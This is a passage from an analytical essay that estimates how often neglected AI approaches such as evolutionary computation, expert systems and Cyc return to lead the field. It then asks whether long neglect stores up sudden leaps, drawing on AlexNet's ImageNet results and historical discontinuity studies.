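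Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Better scheduling from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, according to Google Cloud. Faster code from AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

A year later, the uses had widened. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, a circuit built into Google's next AI chip, and delivery routes 10.4% more efficient than a logistics company's already optimized ones. Other groups have built open versions. One, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

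### What evolution contributed

An evolutionary system's good results may not come from evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examines how much evolution adds by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's math problems. One method asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The other works in rounds, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. Neither favors high-scoring programs during the search, so both lack the selection that defines an evolutionary algorithm.

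Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Separate sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. These results suggest that selection contributes little compared with the language model. Novikov and colleagues likewise found that AlphaEvolve did better with better language models. Selection may still be useful, since ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem and was the best of the three methods on three problems.

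How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all three methods reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes the experts spending many months working out the goals and constraints that would lead the system to valid solutions.

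Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analyzed 121 runs of four such systems, with 100 rounds in each. The systems most often adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best program at the end was typically only four to six generations removed from the starting one, so most of the 100 rounds produced programs that were not among its ancestors.

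Evolution normally produces branches that lead nowhere, and a short line of descent can still contain important steps. Sampling in rounds also lets new programs build on old ones, which a defender could call evolutionary. But programmers work this way too, and crediting evolutionary computation with every system that revises earlier attempts would stretch the term.

### Whether this is a comeback

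One argument for calling this a comeback is that evolution strategies can handle billions of weights, which researchers had a specific reason to think was impossible. Another is that evolutionary methods do jobs that gradient descent cannot do directly, such as training networks with integer weights or improving a program whose only feedback is a score. Their dependence on outside help should not disqualify them, because neural networks needed graphics processors for their own comeback.

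Evolutionary computation got much more from deep learning than faster hardware. Evolution strategies fine-tune networks that backpropagation has already trained, and AlphaEvolve could not propose changes without a language model that was also trained by backpropagation. Experiments by Gideoni and colleagues suggest that AlphaEvolve would still get many of its results without selection by score. AlexNet, in contrast, made the hand-designed image features of its rivals unnecessary.

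The 2018 forecast by Miikkulainen, Hodjat and colleagues was partly right. Computing power did help evolutionary computation, as they expected, and EGGROLL can run a population of over a million small networks on a single graphics processor. But the largest gains came from trained networks, so they were possible only after deep learning, a rival approach, had succeeded.

Evolutionary computation is therefore best described as having been absorbed into deep learning. It paid off first in engineering niches and then on a larger scale within deep learning, but it has not replaced backpropagation or the language model. An estimate of how often neglected approaches come back should count it as a success if the forecast is about useful methods, but not if it is about new paradigms. To count as a new paradigm, an evolution strategy would have to train a large language model from scratch as well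 as backpropagation does, in similar computing time. The closest attempt so far took about 180 times as much computing time on a very small network.

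## How often neglected approaches come back

Of 15 approaches that researchers once promoted as routes to AI and later neglected, only neural networks have returned to lead the field. This suggests that a typical neglected approach has about a 12% chance of doing the same. The figure doubles if returning as part of deep learning counts, as evolutionary computation did, and it depends heavily on what counts as one approach.

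### Rules for counting

It is easy to get almost any answer by adjusting the rules after looking at the cases, so the rules come first:

1. An approach has its own basic mechanism, and at some point well-known researchers presented it as a route to AI or as a general way for machines to learn.
2. It counts as neglected once it has had a small share of AI research for at least three years.
3. A comeback means that a neglected approach becomes the leading approach in AI.
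4. Absorption means that it returns as a component of the leading approach.
5. An approach has a niche if people still use it for particular jobs.

An approach can become neglected even if no researchers leave it, because neglect depends on its share of research. *Technology changes fast*, an essay on forgotten technologies, reports a quick library search for the symbolic AI languages Lisp and Prolog. Just under 7% of AI papers from 1980 to 2009 mentioned at least one of them, compared with 1.5% after 2010. If researchers published nearly five times as many AI papers a year in the later period, the number mentioning either language each year stayed about the same.

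Ideally, someone would have listed the approaches before knowing which would return. A few such lists exist. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a guide for clients of the advisory firm Gartner, named expert systems, genetic algorithms and fuzzy logic among the AI technologies of the 1980s that had shrunk to niches but might re-emerge. Their examples did not include neural networks, although AlexNet came only nine years later. The rest of the list below relies on hindsight, so it probably leaves out approaches that failed so completely that few people remember them.

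### The 15 approaches

Expert systems apply rules that programmers collect from human specialists. In logic programming, the programmer states a problem as logical sentences and the computer searches for a proof. Japan built its Fifth Generation computer project around logic programming from 1982 to 1992. Fuzzy logic allows statements to be partly true, which is useful in machine controllers. Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, link events by probabilities and update those probabilities as observations arrive. Behavior-based robotics, Rodney Brooks's project at MIT, connects a robot's sensors to its actions without a detailed model of the world.

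Kernel methods classify an item by its similarity to stored examples, and the best-known of them, the support vector machine, was developed at Bell Labs in the 1990s. Reservoir computing sends data through a fixed random network and trains only the output weights. Herbert Jaeger and Wolfgang Maass independently developed versions of it around 2001. Maass had promoted spiking networks in 1997 as the third generation of neural networks. John Koza's 1992 book made genetic programming widely known. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program was an early success for reinforcement learning that same year, but the method's wider return began only with DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2013.

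The order in which approaches rose and fell in the table comes partly from Thomas Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM and partly from Hao (2019), *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*. The dates for the start and end of each period of neglect are rough judgments, and most could be off by five years.

| Approach | Began | Peak | Neglected (years) | Standing in 2026 | Basis for the dates |
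|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1943 | Early 1960s, late 1980s | 1965–85 and 1995–2012 (37) | Comeback | Haigh |
| Expert systems | 1960s | 1986 | Since 1990 (36) | Niche, as business rules | Haigh |
| Logic programming | 1972 | 1980s | Since 1992 (34) | Niche | Fifth Generation project |
| Cyc | 1984 | About 1990 | Since 1995 (31) | Out of favor | Move to its own company |
| Spiking networks | 1990s | None yet | Since 1997 (29) | Undecided | Maass's 1997 paper |
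| Behavior-based robotics | 1980s | 1990s | Since 2000 (26) | Niche | Haigh |
| Fuzzy logic | 1965 | About 1990 | Since 2000 (26) | Niche | Linden and Fenn |
| Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies | 1960s | 1990s | 2003–25 (22) | Absorbed | Linden and Fenn |
| Genetic programming | 1980s | 1990s | 2005–25 (20) | Absorbed | Koza's book, AlphaEvolve |
| Reinforcement learning | 1950s | Early 1990s | 1995–2013 (18) | Absorbed | Tesauro's and DeepMind's programs |
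| Hierarchical temporal memory | 2004 | 2000s | Since 2010 (16) | Out of favor | Jeff Hawkins's projects |
| Reservoir computing | 2001 | 2000s | Since 2010 (16) | Niche | Work by Jaeger and Maass |
| Bayesian networks | 1980s | 1990s | Since 2012 (14) | Niche | Haigh, Hao |
| Kernel methods | 1990s | 2000s | Since 2012 (14) | Niche | Hao |
| Capsule networks | 2011 | 2017–19 | Since 2022 (4) | Out of favor | De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues |

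Reinforcement learning comes closest to a second comeback. It is now a standard part of training language models, and many researchers would call it a leading approach in its own right. But it succeeded by training neural networks, so under these rules it counts as absorbed.

An approach that survives only in a niche can still be widely used. After the market for expert systems collapsed, companies kept automating their procedures with rules, and according to Haigh, they were calling the same idea "business logic" in the 1990s. Brooks's company iRobot had sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners by the early 2000s. If an approach only had to be useful to somebody, most of those in the table would count as successes.

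### Cyc and hierarchical temporal memory

Cyc and hierarchical temporal memory barely qualify as paradigms, because one organization did most of the work on each. Their records are still useful, since each had a famous founder, a clear theory and decades to prove it.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. He thought expert systems failed outside their narrow subjects because they lacked common sense, so he had people write common sense down, one logical statement at a time. Two sentences that Haigh remembers from a class on language processing show why this knowledge would help: "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana." A program that knows that fruit flies exist and time flies do not can tell that "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and part of a noun in the second.

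Lenat expected that after about a decade of work by hand, Cyc would know enough to learn by reading. It never reached that point, although it grew to hold tens of millions of statements and his company, Cycorp, found paying customers. Meanwhile, IBM researchers were estimating how likely one word was to follow another, using text that included 100 million words of legal documents from IBM's antitrust defense. By about 1992, such statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in language processing. In 2023, shortly before he died, Lenat wrote a paper with Gary Marcus that proposed combining Cyc with language models. That would absorb Cyc into the statistical approach, so it wouldn't count as a comeback.

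Hierarchical temporal memory came from Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot. In his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, he argued that every part of the brain's outer layer runs the same basic procedure, learning sequences and predicting what comes next. The following year he co-founded Numenta to turn the theory into software. Numenta's networks keep only a few percent of their cells active at a time and learn by strengthening local connections, without backpropagation.

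The software had a small market in detecting unusual patterns in streams of data, such as readings from computer servers. It did not compete with deep learning on images or language. Numenta later used an idea from the software, keeping most of a network inactive, to make ordinary neural networks run faster. In 2024 Hawkins's group launched the Thousand Brains Project, which develops a revised version of the theory as open-source software.

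### The estimate from Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate a rate from a small number of cases. Suppose that, before seeing any cases, a forecaster considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which keeps a short run of failures from producing an estimate of 0%. One comeback in 15 cases gives an estimate of 2/17, or about 12%. With so few cases, the uncertainty is large. Under the same starting assumption, there is a 90% chance the true rate is between about 2% and 26%.

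Including absorption raises the estimate. Reinforcement learning clearly belongs in this wider count, but the two evolutionary entries are harder to judge. Google uses AlphaEvolve, which resembles genetic programming, but selection may contribute little to its results. Evolution strategies do produce the results credited to them, but so far mostly in research papers. Counting the two as one success gives three successes in 15, for an estimate of 4/17, or about 24%. Counting them separately raises it to 29%.

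The strict figure of 12% is flawed because neural networks were certain to be on the list. Their comeback is why people ask how often neglected approaches return. Without them, the record is no comebacks in 14, and Laplace's rule gives 1/16, or about 6%. But their comeback did happen, so leaving them out goes too far. A figure between 6% and 12% seems fairer.

The list may also be missing a success. Claude Shannon modeled English statistically in the 1940s, and the method lost favor among linguists after Noam Chomsky attacked it in 1957. IBM's later revival of it looks like a comeback, though it was limited to language and the IBM group did not think of its work as AI. Adding it would make two comebacks in 16, or 12.5%.

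### Families and their members

Neural networks are a family of methods, many of which did not come back. John Hopfield's 1982 networks store patterns and recover them from damaged copies. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton, but few AI systems use his original design. Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing maps, which place similar items near each other on a grid, are now a minor tool for exploring data. Boltzmann machines, which learn by settling into probable states, helped Hinton's group train deep networks in 2006, but within a few years researchers replaced them with simpler methods.

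Three of eight neural network designs from before 2000 came back: convolutional networks, recurrent networks and ordinary multilayer networks. The five that did not were single-layer perceptrons, Hopfield networks, self-organizing maps, Boltzmann machines and radial basis function networks (which respond to an input's distance from stored points). If these eight designs replace the single entry for neural networks, there are three comebacks in 22 cases and the estimate rises from 12% to 17%.

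But splitting only the winning family is unfair, because expert systems, Bayesian networks and the others also had varieties. If each of the other 14 entries were split into three, and none of those returned to lead the field, there would be three comebacks in 50 cases, or 6%. Members of a family also tend to rise together. Graphics processors helped all three successful designs, so their comebacks are weaker evidence than three separate ones would be.

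A coarser list moves the figure the other way. Haigh recounts that the philosopher Andy Clark, in a 1996 textbook, divided AI into three main approaches: symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life. Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers, included both Brooks's robots and genetic algorithms. One comeback among three approaches gives 2/5, or 40%.

A forecaster should therefore use cases about as broad as the approach in question. Capsule networks are one design within the neural network family, so the rate for individual designs suits them better. Marcus's hopes for symbolic methods concern a whole family, which may deserve a higher starting figure, but three cases are far too few to estimate how much higher.

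### Failures that are not yet final

Statisticians call a case censored if observation stops before its outcome is known. Every approach in the table that has not come back is censored, because it could still return after 2026. Even neural networks would have looked like a failure in 2011. A forecaster applying the same rules that year would have found ten neglected approaches and no comebacks, and Laplace's rule would have given 8%.

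Some judgments about other technologies have also proved wrong. In 2019, the Issues in Science and Technology essay *What's Behind Technological Hype?* gave driverless vehicles as an example of overhyped technology. By 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week. The essay expressed equal doubt about hyperloop, a plan to send passenger pods through near-vacuum tubes, and the best-known hyperloop company closed in 2023. The essay's doubts about costs and profits may have been fair for both technologies at the time, but a researcher who had recorded both as final failures would have been wrong about driverless vehicles.

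How long an approach has been neglected also matters. Suppose one forecaster thinks neglected approaches have a 5% chance of a comeback per decade, and another thinks 20%. After four years of neglect, the first would expect capsule networks to still be out of favor with 98% probability, and the second with 91%, so the lack of a comeback barely helps us tell who is right. For expert systems, after 36 years, the probabilities are 83% and 45%. A simple count gives recently neglected approaches as much weight as old ones, even though they provide weaker evidence.

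Counting decades instead of approaches solves this problem. Together, the 15 approaches have spent about 343 years in neglect, or 34.3 decades. One comeback in that time is a raw rate of 2.9% per decade. Treating each decade as a trial in Laplace's rule gives (1 + 1)/(34.3 + 2), or 5.5%. The second figure is higher because the rule adds an imaginary success, which matters a lot when there is only one real one.

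| What counts as a success | Successes | Chance per approach | Chance per decade of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comebacks only, leaving out neural networks | 0 of 14 | 6% | 3% |
| Comebacks only | 1 of 15 | 12% | 5.5% |
| Comebacks, with half credit for each absorbed approach | 2.5 of 15 | 21% | 10% |
| Comebacks and absorption, with evolution counted once | 3 of 15 | 24% | 11% |
| Comebacks and absorption, with both branches of evolution | 4 of 15 | 29% | 14% |

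The rate per decade is more useful for forecasting because it covers a set period. At 5.5% per decade, an approach has about a 16% chance of a comeback within 30 years. Eleven of the 15 approaches are still neglected. If their chances were independent, the chance of at least one returning to lead the field within a decade would be 46%, but that is probably too high because they would be competing for the same position.

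The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful. Haigh describes how the loss of faith in expert systems after the 1980s made room for new ideas. Neglected approaches probably have a better chance when the leading approach is in trouble, and deep learning in 2026 is still improving quickly.

Hao's article illustrates the risk of expecting regular turnover. It lists the techniques favored in each period: neural networks in the 1950s and 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, expert systems and their relatives in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. One of the five techniques that lost the lead has regained it. Hao suggested in 2019 that the era of deep learning might also be coming to an end, but neural networks still lead seven years later.

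### Evidence from Gartner's hype cycle

Other technologies provide a larger sample. Since 1995 Gartner has published charts that place new technologies on a curve called the hype cycle. Expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly as useful products appear. The curve implies that disappointment leads to recovery, but critics such as the writer David Gerard object that most new technologies never succeed. He finds the chart least helpful in the trough, because nobody has evidence then that the technology will recover.

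The Economist estimated in 2024 that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough never rise again. The 40% that do recover is well above any figure for AI approaches in the table. Part of the reason is that recovery here means widespread use, not leadership of a field, so it is fairer to compare the 40% with the 24% to 29% for comebacks and absorption together.

Gartner's labels also tend to name what a technology does, while an approach to AI is a particular method. In 2003, Linden and Fenn listed four "ghost" technologies that worked but had found too few users: internet terminals, interactive television, powerline networking and video on demand. Video on demand has since become the usual way to watch films at home, through internet services that hardly existed then. They also listed intelligent agents among the "phoenix" technologies, which kept going in and out of fashion. Agents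 are widely used in 2026, but they run on language models, which are very different from the software called agents in the 1990s.

A goal can come back even if the method first used to pursue it fails. Linden and Fenn give the example of high-definition television, where a digital version replaced the analog one. A forecaster who bet on sharper television would have been right, even if betting on analog circuits would have been a mistake. Recovery rates for Gartner's technologies therefore probably overstate the prospects of any particular approach to AI, because an approach comes back only if that approach works.

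Gartner's hype cycle charts are also a poor record of what happened to each technology. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed every annual chart for emerging technologies. Of the technologies on the first chart, object-oriented programming became universal, "emergent computing" vanished from public discussion, and speech recognition took decades longer than Gartner expected. Mullany counted more than 200 technologies across the charts, over 50 of which appeared in only one year.

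A technology that disappears from Gartner's chart has not necessarily failed. The University of Sydney researchers Peter and Riemer discuss several that were on the 2017 chart but not the 2018 one. Gartner's analysts may drop a technology because it failed, because it became ordinary or to make room for others, and they have at times limited entries to three years. They dropped "big data" while companies were still adopting it. The chart can also omit successes. One analyst recalled that Gartner's analysts at first dismissed the smartphone's potential and left it off.

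Academic studies do little to settle this. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the hype cycle in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies with Gartner's reports. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, complain that researchers have mostly tried to confirm that hype cycles exist, without explaining why expectations rise and fall. The 40% figure is therefore best treated as a rough upper estimate for AI approaches.

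### Whether such a rate means anything

A skeptic can object that 15 cases are too few and too varied to give a meaningful rate. Cyc was one team's project, while neural networks involved thousands of researchers in several disciplines. Some approaches needed faster computers than were available at first, and others did not. The estimates above range from 3% per decade to 40% per approach, depending on choices about which reasonable people could disagree.

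*Technology changes fast* lends some support to this objection. In December 2006 a comedy website published a story joking that an expert on neural networks could work only as a professor. Within six months Nvidia had released CUDA, the software that let researchers run neural networks on its graphics processors, and AlexNet followed in 2012. According to the essay, it is doubtful that anyone outside a few academic fields could have rationally predicted this.

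Yet the same essay also says that most research never justifies the effort and that most old technologies would fail again if people revived them. That is a base rate without a number. People who refuse to estimate the number still have to decide how seriously to take the next revival argument, and the case that comes to mind is neural networks, which on its own would suggest a comeback rate of 100%. A rough estimate of 12% could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it is much closer to the historical record than 100%.

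Because the cases differ, there is good reason to move away from the average once there is evidence about a particular approach. A 12% chance corresponds to odds of about 2 to 15. If an experiment's result is three times as likely for an approach that will come back as for one that won't, the odds become 6 to 15 and the chance rises to 29%. If the result is instead three times as likely for an approach that won't come back, the chance falls to about 4%.

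## Whether the long delay stored up a sudden leap

Step 5 of the revival argument is that a comeback may be sudden, because computing power and data have grown while the approach was out of favor. This is true only if something other than computing power and data was holding the approach back. Neural networks were held back mostly by a lack of those two things, so the delay built up little potential for a sudden leap. AlexNet's win in 2012 was worth roughly three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, which is modest compared with jumps in some other technologies. Progress stayed much faster afterwards, which was a bigger change than the jump itself.

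### What an overhang is

The usual word for stored-up progress is "overhang". Here it means unused resources, such as computing power, that would suddenly become productive if a missing ingredient were added.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, defines a narrower term in *Hardware overhang*. A hardware overhang exists if there are already enough computers to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone writes the software for one. Many copies of the first powerful system would then soon be running. If the software comes first, the first system is very expensive to run and such systems stay rare for a while.

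The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *Taboo “compute overhang”* that the term has no agreed meaning and that writers should avoid it or define it every time. When he asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He finds that definition useless because, with good enough methods, very little hardware would be enough. He suggests instead that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A commenter on his post preferred to ask whether AI is one or a few easy insights away from needing far less computing power.

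These definitions mix up unused computing power with unused ideas. When the machines already exist, a new idea can be put to use as soon as someone thinks of it, so progress can be sudden. Methods that need better machines tend to become practical gradually, because machines normally improve a little every year.

A stock of unused computing power can be measured in years of growth. If researchers could use K times as much computing power as they do, and the amount they use doubles every D years, the stock equals D × log₂K years of growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the computing power used to train notable systems doubled about every 21 months before 2010. At that pace, if researchers could have used a hundred times as much as they did, the stock would have equaled about 12 years of growth.

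### Two explanations of the delay

Suppose a laboratory can afford one unit of computing power today, and the amount it can afford doubles every two years. An approach needs about 1,000 units to beat its rivals, and researchers already know everything else they need to make it work. After 20 years the laboratory can afford 1,024 units. The approach catches up with its rivals and then improves as fast as computers do.

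Now suppose the approach needs only 32 units, which computers reach in year 10, but nobody finds the right way to train it until year 20. By then the laboratory has 32 times as much computing power as the approach needs, so the approach can leap far ahead at once.

Neural networks may have failed for 20 years because they lacked resources, or because they lacked techniques that older machines could have run. An outsider would see the same failure either way, but the two explanations support opposite forecasts. The history is a reason to expect a leap from the next neglected approach only if the missing piece was technique. Present-day forecasts of a leap usually depend on a missing idea, so they require the second explanation.

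Hinton has blamed both resources and technique. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he said that computers in the 1990s had been thousands of times too slow and labeled datasets hundreds of times too small. He also said that researchers had started training with weights that were too small, so the gradients died out on their way back through the layers. A University of Waterloo lecture slide attributes four lessons to him: computers were millions of times too slow, labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, the starting weights were bad, and the function inside each unit was wrong. The slide's multiples differ from those in the lecture, so both sets are rough impressions rather than measurements.

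The best evidence for the resource explanation comes from an experiment that changed little except the hardware. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain networks with up to nine hidden layers by ordinary backpropagation on one graphics card. They used simple random starting weights and an older, smooth activation function. Their best network, which had 12 million weights, made 35 mistakes on the 10,000 MNIST test digits, a record at the time. Training it took 115 hours on the card, which was about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, and would have taken about six months without it. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

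AlexNet supports the same explanation. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes its design as close to Yann LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but AlexNet had 60 million weights, compared with 60,000 in a LeCun network of 1998. No chip of the early 1990s could have trained it, and the labeled photographs it needed did not exist yet. Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton, which built ImageNet, first calculated that students would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. Using an online marketplace for small paid tasks cut that to two years.

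Better training techniques mattered too. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed that backpropagation worked in deep networks if the starting weights were well chosen, and AlexNet used a new technique called dropout, which switches off random units during training. In 2022 an AI researcher tested how much such techniques could have done on old machines by rebuilding a digit-reading network that LeCun's group had published in 1989. With the original design and amount of data, the copy misread 4.1% of the test digits. Modern training techniques cut that to 1.6% without enlarging the network. Training took about four times as long, so a 1989 workstation would have needed 12 days instead of three.

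So anyone with the right ideas could have made some progress in 1989. But the researcher soon ran out of easy improvements and judged that going much further would take a larger network and a faster computer. Reading digits with 60% fewer errors would have been useful to banks, but it would not have produced AlexNet.

Language models show a similar pattern. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much computing power the new ideas of 2012 to 2023 saved. The saving was less than a hundredfold for small models but about 3,400-fold at the scale of 2023's leading models, because the most valuable ideas help more as models grow. Even the small models used about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, five times the level that the trend in Sevilla and colleagues' data had reached by 2010, so the same ideas would probably have helped much less in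 the 1990s. The 3,400-fold figure is extrapolated from networks with fewer than 30 million weights and could be far from the true value.

The same finding is also the best argument for an overhang. If an idea only pays off at large scale, researchers who test it on small models may dismiss it, and the computers it needs may already exist by the time somebody tries it properly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from an older recurrent design to the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017. Computing power for training was by then doubling about every six months, so the saving equalled roughly three years of growth. The idea did produce a real leap, but within the leading approach, where people with large computers were constantly trying new designs.

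Overall, the evidence suggests that a lack of resources held neural networks back more than a lack of techniques. Better techniques would have helped on the machines of the 1990s, but not enough for the tasks that made neural networks famous.

### Graphics processors before 2012

One overhang did exist. By the mid-2000s, millions of people owned graphics cards that could train neural networks, but they used them for games. Suitable software was lacking, and until 2007 a programmer had to write a calculation as a set of drawing operations. A 40-fold speedup equaled more than nine years of growth at the old pace, so a sudden release of this overhang would have been easy to notice.

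Progress came gradually. Researchers trained a two-layer network on a graphics processor in 2005 and a convolutional network by 2006, with modest gains in speed. By 2009 others had trained a network with 100 million weights, more than AlexNet later had. After a 2010 record in digit recognition, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on two sets of object images, including an error rate of 19.5% on CIFAR-10.

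Later in 2011 the same laboratory, in Lugano, won a traffic sign recognition contest. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) gives its error rate as 0.56%, half the rate of the human test subjects and a sixth the rate of the best method without neural networks. In the qualifying round a few months earlier, it had narrowly beaten another neural network, with an error rate of 1.02% against 1.03%. In 2012 the laboratory won contests in tracing nerve cells in microscope images and finding dividing cells in breast cancer tissue. Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) counts eight contest wins for his team since 2009. He ran the laboratory and stands to gain from the credit, but contest results are easy to check.

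Because of results like these, Sevilla and colleagues date the deep learning era from 2010 instead of 2012. They found no noticeable jump in training computation at either date, only faster growth. This doesn't settle whether an outsider could have used such early results to decide which approach to back.

### Measuring AlexNet's jump

The ImageNet contest gave each program five guesses per photograph and counted an error if none was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' account, gives the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The 15.3% figure that many people quote for AlexNet comes from a version trained with extra images.

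AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures AlexNet's jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 from 2011 to 2012, so AlexNet's gain equaled 9.4/2.4 = 3.9 years of progress. Because it took one year, the jump ahead of the trend was about three years.

That calculation assumes every percentage point is equally hard to gain. AI Impacts doubts this, since cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The alternatives are to measure progress by the logarithm of the error rate, which treats each halving as equal, or by the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the number of photographs per mistake.

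| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Ratio | Jump after subtracting one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 3 years |
| Logarithm of error rate | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4 years |
| Photographs per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 years |

All three figures depend on a single earlier gain, between 2010 and 2011. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, at 26.8%, the jumps would have been about 6, 9 and 12 years. If it had been one point lower, they would have been about 1.5, 2 and 3 years. AI Impacts describes the shape of the earlier trend as "entirely ambiguous", and there were only two earlier results, the minimum its method allows.

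MNIST shows how misleading such a short record can be. The best published networks misread 40 digits in 2003, 39 in 2006 and 35 in 2010. At the earlier rate of one digit every three years, the final improvement of four digits should have taken 12 years. It took four years, so by the same method this minor improvement is a jump of eight years, larger than AlexNet's on any scale.

AlexNet was clearly ahead of its rivals but probably not decades ahead of the trend. The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, which suggests the older methods had stalled.

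### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts made this measurement as part of a larger search for sudden progress, which used the same method for every technology. Suppose a technology had reached 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, ignores jumps of less than ten years and calls those of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if it lies clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend.

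*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends and reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the Pyramid of Djoser. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. The two AI trends, image recognition (AlexNet) and computer chess, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

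A third is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Each trend averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years. The size of a jump also depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing faster than that.

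AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that if a technology stands still for 100 years and then makes 100 years of progress at once, the method records a discontinuity of zero. This matters for neglected approaches because believers in an overhang predict a long wait followed by a rapid catch-up, and a low count of discontinuities does not rule out such episodes. It hardly affects AlexNet's measurement, because only one year had passed since the previous winner.

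Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about sudden progress. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, had jumps that looked big. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. For a technology that jumps at all, he put the chance of a jump in any given year at about 1%.

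These are one person's judgments, based mostly on Wikipedia articles. AI Impacts had already studied eight of Sempere's cases, which allows a partial check. He had rated seven of them as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three, which roughly matches his guess of one third.

Neither study sorted technologies by how long people had neglected them, so neither can show whether waiting makes a jump more likely. The closest evidence is that jumps were more common in things few people were trying to improve. AI Impacts' trends for single features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for its other trends. This slightly supports the expectation of surprises from neglected fields, though a jump in something nobody cares about may not matter much.

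### How steady progress can look like a jump

A measured jump can occur without a sudden improvement. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and liners had been getting slightly faster for about 80 years. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop at an average of 106 knots, about four times the liners' record. AI Impacts measures this as a jump of 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

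Planes had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count as a sudden leap. But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Speed and range both improved over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed didn't affect the transatlantic record until planes had enough range to cross.

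If planes had always been able to cross, the record would have passed from ships to planes when the two were equally fast. It would then have climbed more steeply, but not jumped. A jump also requires something that keeps the new technology out of the record until it is well ahead, which here was the planes' limited range.

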